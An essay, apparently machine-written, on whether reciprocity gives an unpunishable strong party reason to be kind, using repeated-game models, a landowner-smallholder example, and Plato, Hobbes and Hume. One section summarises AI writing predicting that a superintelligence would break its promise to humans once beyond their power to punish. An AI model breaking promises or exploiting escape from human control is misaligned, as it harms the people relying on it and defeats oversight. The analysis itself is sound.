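# Can reciprocity give an agent that no one can punish a reason to be kind?

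## The question and the games used to state it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. It can explain why agents who care nothing for each other may still cooperate. If they expect to meet again, each has a reason to treat the other well, because the other can return help for help and harm for harm. Reciprocity is conduct that depends in this way on how the other party has behaved. The explanation is most convincing when the agents are rough equals, and it becomes doubtful when one has nothing to fear from the other.

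Suppose a landowner controls the sluice gate on a stream, and a smallholder farms the land below. In a dry week, the landowner could let some water through. This would leave the landowner worse off by 1, in whatever units measure what the landowner wants, and would save a crop worth 5 to the smallholder. The smallholder has no money or anything else to give in return, and cannot go to court or break the gate. Does the landowner have a reason to open it?

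The question here is whether reciprocity could move a landowner who is indifferent to the smallholder to be kind, and on what conditions. The smallholder's need may be reason enough for kindness, as many people would say, but that reason does not involve reciprocity and will not move an indifferent landowner. The landowner is an example of a strong party, the agent whose kindness is in question. The smallholder is the weak party, which cannot retaliate. Benevolence will mean accepting a loss to benefit another, for now leaving the motive open.

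### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why cooperating is difficult. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers the same terms to two robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences for possessing firearms. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

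Game theorists replace the prison terms with numbers, and call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are now standard. In each cell below, the first number goes to the player who chooses the row, and higher is better.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

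Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) defines as a set of choices in which nobody could do better by acting differently, given what the others are doing. So neither player can improve on the outcome alone, even though both can see that it is bad for them.

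In this game, cooperation has no fixed cost or benefit. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 if the other cooperates (3 instead of 5) but by only 1 if the other defects. The donation game is simpler because it fixes both. Each player decides whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b > c > 0. The table gives the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
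|---|---|---|
| **Give** | b − c | −c |
| **Keep** | b | 0 |

Keeping always leaves a player exactly c better off than giving, yet two givers do better than two keepers, so every donation game is a prisoner's dilemma. But not every prisoner's dilemma is a donation game. Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, tests for this by checking whether the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same sum as the other two payoffs. For Axelrod's numbers the sums are 3 + 1 = 4 and 5 + 0 = 5, so no single pair of values for b and c will reproduce them.

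Ordinary exchange passes the test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the dilemma, Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. Here c is a cap's value to the person who gives it up, and b is its value to the person who receives it. The swap happens only if both hand over their caps.

The landowner's choice is half of a donation game. Only one party has a move: pay 1 so that the other gains 5, or pay nothing. Marshall treats interactions of this kind, in which one party is the possible altruist and the other the possible beneficiary, as a basic type of their own. Something goes missing along with the second player's move. In the prisoner's dilemma both parties regret the equilibrium, and each would gladly sign an agreement to leave it. In the one-sided game the landowner who keeps the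 gate shut gets 0, which is the best result on offer to someone who values only the water. There is nothing to regret, and no agreement that such a landowner would want to sign. (The dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other can only accept the division, puts experimental subjects in much the same position.)

A party that is not generally weak can also become helpless because of the order of events. *Of the obligation of promises* (1740), a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, describes two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Both would profit if the second farmer helped with the first harvest today and the first returned the help tomorrow. But neither feels any kindness toward the other. The second farmer expects no help in return, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests. The two are equals, but the farmer who helps first has nothing left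 to withhold by the time the other must choose.

### One round and many

Hume's farmers fail to cooperate because he first describes them as if they would deal with each other only once. Players can respond to a defection in a later round if the game is repeated, but not in a one-shot game, which they play only once.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND Corporation researchers usually credited with discovering the dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The players did not always defect. Commenting on a draft of the report, the mathematician John Nash distinguished between a series of known length and one that might always continue, a distinction the field still relies on. If both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other cannot respond afterward. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last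 one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends on a known last round, so it does not apply to an open-ended series.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next round relative to this one, and it determines how much an open-ended future matters. An agent with a δ of 0.9 counts 3 points in the next round as 2.7 now, 3 points in the round after that as 2.43, and an endless run of 3s, beginning today, as 30. For an agent with a δ of 0.2, the same endless run is worth 3.75, only 0.75 more than today's payoff. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is nearly the same. Theorists call it the shadow of the future, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions its use in explaining why customers leave better tips in local restaurants than in distant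 ones. If δ is high enough for the payoffs in question, an agent that cares only about its own total can do best by cooperating.

The best-known strategy for repeated play is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In the early 1980s Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit for tat won. It won again in a second tournament with sixty-three entrants, all of whom had seen the results of the first. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it never defects first, it answers defection with defection, it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and it is easy for other players to understand.

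Tit for tat has fared less well in later work. It came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, and a strategy's success in any such tournament depends heavily on which other strategies are entered. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because two players who defect in every round are also in equilibrium. The more modest claim that has survived is that cooperation among self-interested players needs strategies that respond to bad treatment.

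Retaliation here means any later response that leaves the strong party worse off, including the withdrawal of a benefit. Tit for tat, for example, retaliates only by not cooperating for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory and ethics also counts this as punishment.

### What "no possible retaliation" can mean

When retaliation is understood this broadly, the phrase "no possible retaliation" covers at least three situations, and people who use it often do not say which they mean. The landowner example can illustrate all of them.

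Suppose the smallholder cannot retaliate, but the neighbours see the shut gate and can refuse to deal with the landowner next year. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) distinguishes direct reciprocity, which requires repeated dealings between the same individuals, from indirect reciprocity, which can work after a single encounter if observers witness it and keep track of reputations. The neighbours must also be willing to act. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, despite whatever damage the Europeans expected to their reputation for future deals.

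Now take away the neighbours, and suppose that the smallholder grows something the landowner likes to eat. No one can hurt the landowner or take anything from them, but the smallholder can still decline to plant. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies this idea to a machine far more capable than any human, which could seize whatever people own. In one of its cases, the machine wants zinc that people produce. Their ability to stop producing it reduces the machine's incentive to steal, because the machine cannot seize what nobody has made yet. Withholding the zinc is retaliation on the broad definition, so describing this machine as beyond retaliation can mean only that no one can attack it or take from it.

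Finally, suppose that the landowner wants nothing anyone else could supply, that no one can harm the landowner, and that neither of these facts will change. Then no one can affect the landowner, so retaliation is impossible in every sense. This is a much stronger condition than "the smallholder cannot fight back", and few if any people have ever met it. People who discuss superintelligence sometimes assume that a machine would meet it.

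### Kind conduct, kind motives and what payoffs include

The landowner who opens the gate might do it for the smallholder's sake or because the neighbours are watching, and the smallholder gets the same water either way. Hume noticed that self-interest can lead people to act kindly once they see that a service now will bring a service later: "I learn to do a service to another, without bearing him any real kindness". He distinguished this self-interested exchange from the services people do for those they love with no prospect of advantage, and he thought that the exchange did not abolish these.

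The reciprocity that game theorists study gives an agent a reason to act kindly. It may also produce a kind motive over time, but that is a further claim about how minds form. A landowner who acts kindly for a return will stop when the return stops. Until then, an observer may be unable to tell that landowner from one whose motive is kindness.

In game theory, a "self-interested" agent is one that has its own preferences about states of the world and acts on them, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*. It need not be selfish, because those preferences may include other people's happiness. Payoffs are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so concern for others changes the payoffs, and therefore the game.

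Suppose an agent adds a fraction w of the other's payoff to its own. The landowner who gives then loses 1 and gains 5w, so has a reason to open the gate whenever w is above one fifth. In general, w must exceed c/b. Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which gives the condition under which natural selection favours altruism between relatives, has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of w. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation becomes the better choice against a defector when w is above one quarter, and against a cooperator when w is above two thirds. If w is above two thirds for both players, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because their preferences have changed even though the listed payoffs have not.

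So the puzzle concerns agents, selfish or not, who lack enough of this concern for the particular party they are dealing with. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that only the order of the players' preferences matters, and that each player could regard its own victory as the most altruistic result. A landowner who wants all the water for a hospital upstream may be admirable, but helps the smallholder no more than a miser would.

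### The argument

The argument that an agent no one can punish has no reason to be kind appears in recent writing about AI. *If Anyone Builds It* considers a bargain in which humans let an AI they could still shut down grow into a superintelligence, and in exchange the AI promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. The book predicts that the AI will break the promise, because it probably will not value keeping promises for its own sake and because no one will be able to punish it once it is a superintelligence. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is more hopeful about cooperation between humans and AI, but it accepts part of the second reason, that humans can no longer enforce an equilibrium once artificial general intelligence surpasses human capabilities.

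Nothing in the reasoning is special to machines. Stated for any strong party, it runs as follows.

1. The strong party gives no weight, for its own sake, to the welfare of the weak party, or to being kind or keeping its word.
2. An agent like that has a reason to bear a cost for the weak party only if it can expect to end up better off, by its own preferences, than if it had refused.
3. It can expect to end up better off only if someone would later treat it worse after a refusal than after help.
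4. No one can do that to the strong party, and the strong party knows it.
5. Therefore the strong party has no reason to bear a cost for the weak party.

"Someone" in the third premise means anyone, including third parties and agents the strong party has not met yet. Treating the strong party worse includes refusing to trade with it.

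## Repeated play when one side cannot punish

By the third premise, the strong party has a reason to help if anyone would later treat it worse for refusing. The weak party is the obvious candidate if the two will meet again. We can use a model of repeated play to work out how much the weak party must be able to withhold and how much weight the strong party must put on the future.

Game theorists usually give players "an equal ability to influence the outcome", as the political scientist Steven Brams remarked (quoted in De Luca 2023, *Power Relations in Game Theory*). The result for equal players is still the place to begin, because it needs only a small change to apply to unequal players.

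### The threshold for cooperation

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, labels the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5 in his numbers), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector (0). Suppose a player's partner follows the strategy Axelrod calls "permanent retaliation", cooperating until the player defects once and defecting in every round after that.

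Cooperating in every round earns the player R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns T once. The partner then defects for good, the player's best reply is to defect too, and every later round pays P, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

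The fraction divides the immediate gain from defecting by that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round.

For Axelrod's payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. At a δ of one half, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, while at 0.2 cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25. Delaying the defection doesn't help, since the player would face the same comparison in any later round.

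There is no harsher punishment that would lower the threshold. A player who always defects gets at least P in each round whatever the partner does, so P for ever is the worst a partner can inflict. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma where the threshold is also one half. Below it, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, and cooperation becomes possible all at once when the threshold is reached.

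Milder punishments require more patience. Against tit for tat, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, steady cooperation matches that only when δ reaches two thirds. But under permanent punishment, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for ever. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched by computer for strategies that can survive mistakes without being open to exploitation. One such strategy answers a lapse with a single defection, then returns to cooperation if the other player accepts the punishment. A weak party might sensibly prefer a strategy like this. The thresholds below assume permanent punishment, so they are the most favourable to the weak party.

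### What the weak party can withhold

Axelrod points out that the two players' payoffs need not be equal, or even in the same units. Each player then has a separate threshold, which depends on that player's own payoffs. Cooperation can last only if both players meet their thresholds, and here it is doubtful whether the strong party does.

In the donation game, T is b, R is b − c and P is 0. The gain from defecting is therefore c, T − P is b, and the condition becomes

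δ ≥ c/b.

Between equals, b is both what a player gives and what it gets. When the parties are unequal, these amounts can be very different. The b in the strong party's condition is what it gets from the weak party and would lose by refusing to help.

Suppose the smallholder grows vegetables and sends the landowner some each week for as long as the landowner keeps opening the gate weekly. Opening the gate still lowers the landowner's payoff by 1, and b is what the vegetables are worth to the landowner. The landowner's condition does not include the 5 that the water is worth to the smallholder, so the smallholder's need, however desperate, gives this landowner no additional reason to meet it.

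The table gives the landowner's threshold for several values of b. In the last column, δ is the chance of another round, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ) (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025, *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*).

| Weekly value of the vegetables to the landowner (b) | Lowest δ at which opening the gate pays | Expected number of weeks at that δ |
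|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 or less | none | none |

If b is 1, the landowner has no reason to continue the exchange, however patient they are. They give up 1 and receive 1, so future exchanges have no net value, and losing them cannot outweigh the 1 the landowner keeps by refusing today. If b is below 1, the landowner is better off without the exchange.

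This holds for help in every round. A party with little to withhold can still obtain occasional help. A smallholder whose vegetables are worth only 0.5 a week cannot get the gate opened weekly, but might get it opened every fourth week. The landowner would then receive vegetables worth 2 for each opening. With a δ of 0.9, a landowner who refused when the fourth week came would save 1 and lose future exchange worth about 2.6.

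The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to b. If a new mechanism reduced what the landowner gives up by opening the gate to 0.01, vegetables worth 0.02 would give the same threshold as vegetables worth 2 do now. An agent that grows more powerful may need others less, which lowers b, but it may also give up less by being kind, which lowers c. Its reasons to cooperate weaken only if b falls proportionally faster than c, and I don't see a general argument that it must.

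The weak party may also be unable to withhold everything it hands over. Suppose the vegetables are worth 2 and the landowner could take 0.75 worth of them from the field without permission. Refusing to open the gate would then cost the landowner only 1.25 a week, and the threshold would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. Axelrod assumes that neither player can eliminate the other, so his analysis leaves out a more extreme case. A landowner who could drive the smallholder out and work the field just as well would lose nothing by refusing.

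### Unequal fines in the laboratory

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) tested what happens when one player can punish more severely than the other. In the experiment, 120 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators got 1 each and two defectors got nothing, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator lost 2. This is a donation game with a cost of 2 and a benefit of 3, so its threshold is two thirds. Each game lasted fifty rounds, but the players knew only that it would last between twenty and a hundred.

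After each round, a player could pay 1 to fine the partner. A fine from a "weak" player took 1 from the partner, and a fine from a "strong" player took 4. Everyone played one game against a partner of the same type and one against a partner of the other type. Players could also sit out any round, so a strong player who defected could not force a weak partner to keep cooperating.

Strong players cooperated in 84% of rounds against strong partners and 78% of rounds against weak ones. Weak players cooperated in 77% and 70%, respectively. Both types therefore cooperated slightly more with a partner who could fine them heavily. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner had cooperated, and also fining them did not make this more likely.

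Weak players could defect and so withhold b, the 3 points that cooperation was worth to the other side, just as strong players could. Only the fines differed. Weak players could also withdraw by sitting out, and they did so in 19% of rounds against strong partners, who sat out only 4%. The 78% is therefore not evidence of kindness toward the helpless. The experiment supports the view that cooperation can survive a large inequality in the power to hurt as long as both sides can withdraw, but it gives no evidence about a partner who can neither hurt the other side nor withdraw.

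*Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two groups with unequal power to punish. The group that loses more by punishing, and punishes less effectively, needs a higher return on cooperation to reach the same level of cooperation. This fits the donation game, where a larger benefit makes cooperation possible at a lower δ.

### The folk theorem

The donation game allows only two actions in each round, so a cleverer arrangement might do more for the weak party. The folk theorem covers all such arrangements.

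The folk theorem depends on a player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. This is 1 in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma and 0 in the donation game, since a player can always defect and the worst the other can do is defect too. Fudenberg and Maskin state the theorem for average payoffs per round. If a mixture of the game's outcomes gives every player more than their minmax payoff on average, then some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game has those same averages, provided the players discount the future little enough.

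In the basic proof, the players follow a plan that produces the averages in question. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. The player gains once from departing but loses in every later round, so a patient enough player will stick to the plan.

This argument has a gap that matters for a weak party. Holding someone to their minmax payoff may hurt the punisher more than the victim, so the victim may doubt that the punisher will do it. One could threaten to punish the punisher for failing to punish, but that threat would need another to back it up. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which each punishment in the series would have to last longer than the one before. Players who discount the future give little weight to the extra rounds, so the series eventually fails.

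Their solution for two players is to have both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan. If either of them departs from the punishment, it starts again from the beginning. Each then has a reason to see it through, because that is the quickest way back. A weak party can therefore make a credible threat that would hurt it more than the strong party, if the threat is temporary and what follows is good enough to wait for. (With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition so that those who carry out a punishment can be rewarded for it.)

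The smallholder does not need anything so elaborate. If the landowner has shut the gate for good, the smallholder gets nothing in return for vegetables and will stop sending them anyway.

The theorem allows many equilibria, and the landowner is much kinder in some than in others. Suppose the vegetables are worth 2 to the landowner and cost the smallholder 1 to grow. If the smallholder sends vegetables and the landowner opens the gate every week, the landowner gets 1 a week on average and the smallholder gets 4. If the smallholder still sends vegetables every week but the landowner opens the gate only every fourth week, the landowner averages 1.75 and the smallholder 0.25. Both arrangements give each side more than 0, so both can be equilibria between patient parties. It can also be an equilibrium for the landowner never to open the gate and the smallholder never to send anything.

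A δ above the threshold therefore allows kindness but does not make it likely. Axelrod proves that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every partner. Against a smallholder who will never send vegetables, even the most patient landowner does best to keep the gate shut. The two parties still have to reach the better equilibrium, and the theorem does not show how.

The theorem also takes the players' payoffs as given, and even a little concern for the other party would change them. A landowner might count a tenth of the smallholder's gains and losses as their own, which is too little to make them open the gate for nothing in return. Their net loss from opening it still falls from 1 to 0.5. If the vegetables are worth 1.25, they now count as 1.15, because the landowner shares a tenth of the smallholder's loss from growing them. The threshold drops from 0.8 to about 0.43,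 so reciprocity and concern can be enough together even when each is too weak alone.

### When only the strong party has a move

Without the vegetables, as in the original example, the landowner each week either opens the gate and gets −1 or keeps it shut and gets 0. Nobody else can do anything that affects the landowner.

The landowner's minmax payoff, the lowest that others can force on a landowner who responds as well as possible, is then 0. But 0 is also the most that the landowner can get. No outcome gives the landowner more than the minmax payoff, so the folk theorem, which requires such an outcome, does not apply.

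In fact, the landowner gives nothing in any equilibrium. The landowner never gets more than 0 in any round, so opening the gate even once would make their total negative. Keeping it shut throughout guarantees 0. The landowner could therefore improve on any plan that includes opening the gate, or even some chance of opening it, so no such plan can be part of an equilibrium. This holds for any δ and any length of game, even an endless one, because the landowner's future is the same whatever they do.

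The smallholder may have choices, such as what to plant or whether to curse the landowner. The result is the same as long as none of these choices affects anything the landowner cares about. If the landowner minds being cursed, the smallholder has something to withhold, and the earlier condition applies.

Hübner and colleagues reach a similar result for the public goods game, in which players pay into a common fund that grows and is then shared equally. One of their examples has two players. Each unit the first player pays in grows to 1.5 and returns 0.75 to that player, a loss of 0.25. Each unit from the second player grows to 1.1 and brings the first player 0.55. Their general condition implies that at a δ of 0.9 the first player will contribute at most 1.98 times as much as the second. If the second player contributes 5 in each round, the first can be brought to contribute up to 9.9, but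 if the second contributes nothing, the first will contribute nothing either.

When the strong party can choose how kind to be, the kindness that reciprocity can motivate shrinks gradually toward zero, in proportion to what the weak party can contribute. The gate example has a sharp threshold only because the landowner must open the gate fully or not at all.

### Power that changes over time

So far b has stayed the same from week to week. But a party that depends on others today may not depend on them later. Suppose the landowner is building a glasshouse that will supply all the house's vegetables from week 11 on, and both parties know this. The vegetables are worth 2 to the landowner until then, and nothing afterward.

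From week 11, the landowner has no reason to open the gate. Week 10 is therefore like a known last round, so cooperation fails in week 10, then in week 9, and so on back to week 1. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, credits Hume with the basics of this reasoning, citing Hume's example of the two farmers.

The dealings don't have to end, though. After week 10 the landowner still controls the gate and the smallholder still needs the water, but the smallholder has lost the power to withhold. *If Anyone Builds It* uses broken treaties to make the same point, that a party reaches the last round when it gains supremacy over the other.

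The landowner also loses from this. Ten weeks of exchange would have been worth 10 to the landowner, ignoring discounting, and 40 to the smallholder. They forgo all of it because both foresee a single refusal in week 10.

People often do cooperate in long games with a known end, and Fudenberg and Maskin develop an explanation that other economists had proposed a few years earlier. Each player may think there is a small chance that the other does not calculate and will simply cooperate as long as everyone else has. A calculating player then has something to gain by not defecting first. In the gate example, if each party puts this chance at 5%, cooperating is better than defecting whenever at least 60 weeks remain before the glasshouse is ready. If the chance is 1%, at least 300 weeks must remain. These figures assume the worst about how a calculating opponent behaves, so cooperation might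 last longer.

I would not rely heavily on this. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that one can obtain almost any outcome the folk theorem permits by choosing which kind of irrational player to allow for. The doubt also protects the smallholder only before the shift, because a calculating landowner shuts the gate once the glasshouse is ready.

A more robust escape is for nobody to know when the shift will come. Suppose that each week there is a chance h that the glasshouse will be ready before the next. Once it is ready, the landowner gets the same payoff from then on whether or not they opened the gate in the past. That payoff therefore appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. What the landowner risks by refusing is only the exchange in weeks when the glasshouse is still unfinished, and the chance of reaching next week in that state is 1 − h. The condition becomes

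δ(1 − h) ≥ c/b.

If a landowner has a δ of 0.9 and the vegetables are worth only 1.25, the right-hand side is 0.8. Cooperation is just possible when h is 0.1, because the left-hand side is 0.81, but it fails when h is 0.12 and the left-hand side drops to 0.792. If the vegetables are worth 2, cooperation is possible for h up to about 0.44.

When h is 0.1, the glasshouse will take ten weeks on average, and cooperation can last until the shift. If everyone knew instead that it would be ready after exactly ten weeks, the expected wait would be the same, but cooperation could not begin, at least between players who reason as the theory assumes. With h at 0.44, the average wait is little more than two weeks. In this model, cooperation fails less because independence is near than because the players can name a week after which it is certain.

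For the same reason, cooperation can fail even when the date is uncertain. If both parties know that the glasshouse will be finished by week 50 at the latest, week 49 is the last in which the vegetables could matter, and cooperation unravels backwards from there, even though the glasshouse will probably be ready sooner. The condition above requires that in every week there is still some chance that the dependence will continue.

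The value of independence to the landowner doesn't affect the threshold, provided that present conduct changes neither the date of the shift nor what follows it. Independence could be worth a thousand times as much as all the vegetables, and the threshold would stay the same, because the landowner becomes independent either way. But suppose that opening the gate uses water the builders need, and lowers the chance of finishing this week by one in a thousand. If independence is worth 1,000 more than carrying on as before, the expected loss from that delay is about 0.9 at a δ of 0.9, which nearly doubles what the landowner loses by opening the gate. A strong party with a great deal to gain from independence may therefore refuse even very small favours if they delay it.

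Conduct can also affect power in the other direction. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and Riedl (2021) modelled players whose power depended on their accumulated payoffs. Successful collaborators attracted partners and gained power, then turned aggressive. Other players stopped choosing them as partners, and they lost their power. Cooperation across the population stayed stable, and no one kept a lasting advantage. This result required both partner choice, which let players isolate a bully, and the link between payoffs and power, which meant that isolation weakened the bully. The bullies always had something to lose because their power depended on others' willingness to deal with them.

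## Plato, Hobbes and Hume on those too weak to resist

The bullies in Foley, Smead and Riedl's model needed partners, as most powerful people do. Long before game theory, philosophers imagined people who needed and feared no one, and asked why such people would treat anybody well. The philosophers' conclusions about self-interest are close to what the models imply. They also asked whether the strong owe the weak anything, which payoffs alone cannot settle.

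### Justice as a compromise

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon makes the argument, though he says he does not believe it. He has never heard a satisfying reply, so he puts the case as strongly as he can and asks Socrates to answer it.

On the theory Glaucon describes, doing wrong benefits the wrongdoer less than suffering wrong harms the victim. People who have experienced both, and who cannot get the benefit without the harm, agree not to wrong one another. Justice begins with this agreement, which is a compromise between doing wrong with impunity, the best situation, and suffering wrong without being able to take revenge, the worst. People accept it only because they are too weak to do better, and a man who could do wrong safely would be mad to agree to it.

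Vanderschraaf turns the theory into a game with three strategies. An unjust player tries to exploit the others. A just player cooperates with anyone who is not unjust and retaliates against anyone who is. A player can also become a helpless victim, for example by taking a drug. The table ranks the outcomes for the player who chooses the row, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties.

| | Others are victims | Others are just | Others are unjust |
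|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim** | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Just** | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Unjust** | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The best reply to just people is to be just, because they retaliate against injustice. Universal justice is therefore an equilibrium, and everyone prefers it to universal injustice. But a strong party whose neighbours cannot retaliate is always playing against victims, and the best reply to victims is injustice. Vanderschraaf's victims choose to be helpless and the smallholder did not, but the landowner's ranking is the same either way.

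Glaucon is thinking of theft and murder, while the landowner only refuses to help. The two cases are more alike than they seem, because someone who could steal safely and doesn't gives up the loot to the owner's benefit. This report counts that as benevolent conduct, whatever the motive.

### The ring of Gyges

Glaucon tells a story to show that people are just only because they have to be. In it, a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. When he turns the ring's setting inward, he becomes invisible. He arranges to join the messengers to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

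Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man, and predicts that both men would behave like the shepherd. He adds that if someone had a ring and still left other people's property alone, those who knew would think him a pitiable fool, but would praise him to each other's faces for fear of suffering injustice themselves. Glaucon offers no evidence for his prediction beyond its plausibility, and as a claim about how people would behave, it could be true of most people and false of some.

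The ring also gives less power than Glaucon suggests. Vanderschraaf points out that it makes the shepherd invisible but not invulnerable, so a blind assassin with sharp hearing and smell might still have killed him. Vanderschraaf proposes another moral. If the shepherd had robbed the Lydians while invisible and otherwise lived among them as a respected neighbour, they could have overpowered him easily but would not have known whom to punish.

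A weak party that is strong enough to retaliate is no better protected than the smallholder if it cannot find out who harmed it. A comparison of strength would miss this kind of helplessness.

### Harm to the wrongdoer's own soul

Glaucon makes the challenge as hard as he can by removing every outside reward for being just. He describes a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who suffers whipping, the rack, blinding and finally execution. He compares him with an unjust man who has a perfect reputation, high office, wealth and a wife from any family he likes. Socrates has to show that the just man is better off.

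In Plato's Republic, Socrates answers that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it. A soul is well ordered when reason governs ambition and appetite, and injustice disrupts that order. Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates claims to have proved that justice is best for the soul, whether or not a person has the ring of invisibility. He brings back the rewards of justice that Glaucon had set aside only after this, and adds that the gods know who is just in any case.

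If Plato is right, the third premise of the argument against kindness is false, because the strong party can end up worse off after doing wrong even if nobody treats it worse. This can happen even when the weak party has no power and the wrong is never discovered. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus says that if people believed from childhood that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, each would be his own best guardian.

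The reply works only if the strong party's good depends on how it treats others. The second premise defines "better off" by the agent's own preferences, so a landowner who does not care about the state of their soul will be unmoved. Plato would say that this landowner is mistaken about what is good for them. He may be right about human beings, but he would need a further argument to show that the same is true of every agent that could be powerful. It is also not obvious that keeping a sluice gate shut is the kind of injustice that corrupts a soul.

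### Hobbes on equality and irresistible power

Thomas Hobbes agreed with Glaucon about what unlimited power would mean, but he thought no human being had it. *Leviathan* (1651) starts from the premise that people are nearly equal by nature. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes finds people even more equal in prudence, which he thinks comes from experience, and his evidence is that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom.

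Hobbes argues that people are equal because any of them can kill any other. Since they are equally able to pursue their ends, they have equal hope of achieving them, and any two who want the same thing become enemies. Each then has a reason to attack first, which leads to a war of all against all in which nobody is secure, however strong or wise. It is therefore rational for each person to give up the right to everything if others will do the same, and to keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against him. The strong have the same reason as the weak to accept these terms, since they too can be killed.

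Hobbes considers the opposite case in a later chapter of the book, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, where he asks what gives God the right to rule. He answers that the right comes from God's "Irresistible Power", not from any gratitude people owe him for creating them. By nature, everyone had a right to rule everyone else, but no one could enforce it, so people gave it up for safety. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled the rest as he saw fit. Hobbes applies this to the biblical story of Job, an innocent man whom God afflicts. When Job complains, God answers by pointing to his own power, not to any sin of Job's.

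For Hobbes, a right is a liberty to act or not to act, whereas a law creates an obligation. He is therefore claiming that an irresistible agent breaks no obligation by ruling or afflicting others. He does not predict that such an agent will be cruel, and the ruler he imagines defends the others as well as himself.

No earthly ruler has power of this kind. Hobbes's sovereign is enormously powerful, but only because the subjects have handed over their own strength, and he lists rebellion as the natural punishment for princes who govern negligently. (His reply to the "Foole", who would break a promise once it had paid off, also depends on what other people can do.)

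So Hobbes rejects the fourth premise, that no one can make the strong party worse off, for every relationship between human beings. He would probably have told the landowner that a smallholder with nothing to lose can burn down a house at night. This is a good answer to most landowners, but it depends entirely on the fact that weaker people, alone or together, can harm even the strongest person. Where the weak party has no such power, Hobbes's view is that it cannot even complain of injustice.

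### Hume's creatures

David Hume was less willing to accept that all obligation disappears when equality does. In the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he tries to show that justice exists because it is useful, by describing situations in which it would be useless. Nobody would bother with property if nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared as much about others as about themselves. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them without asking who owns it.

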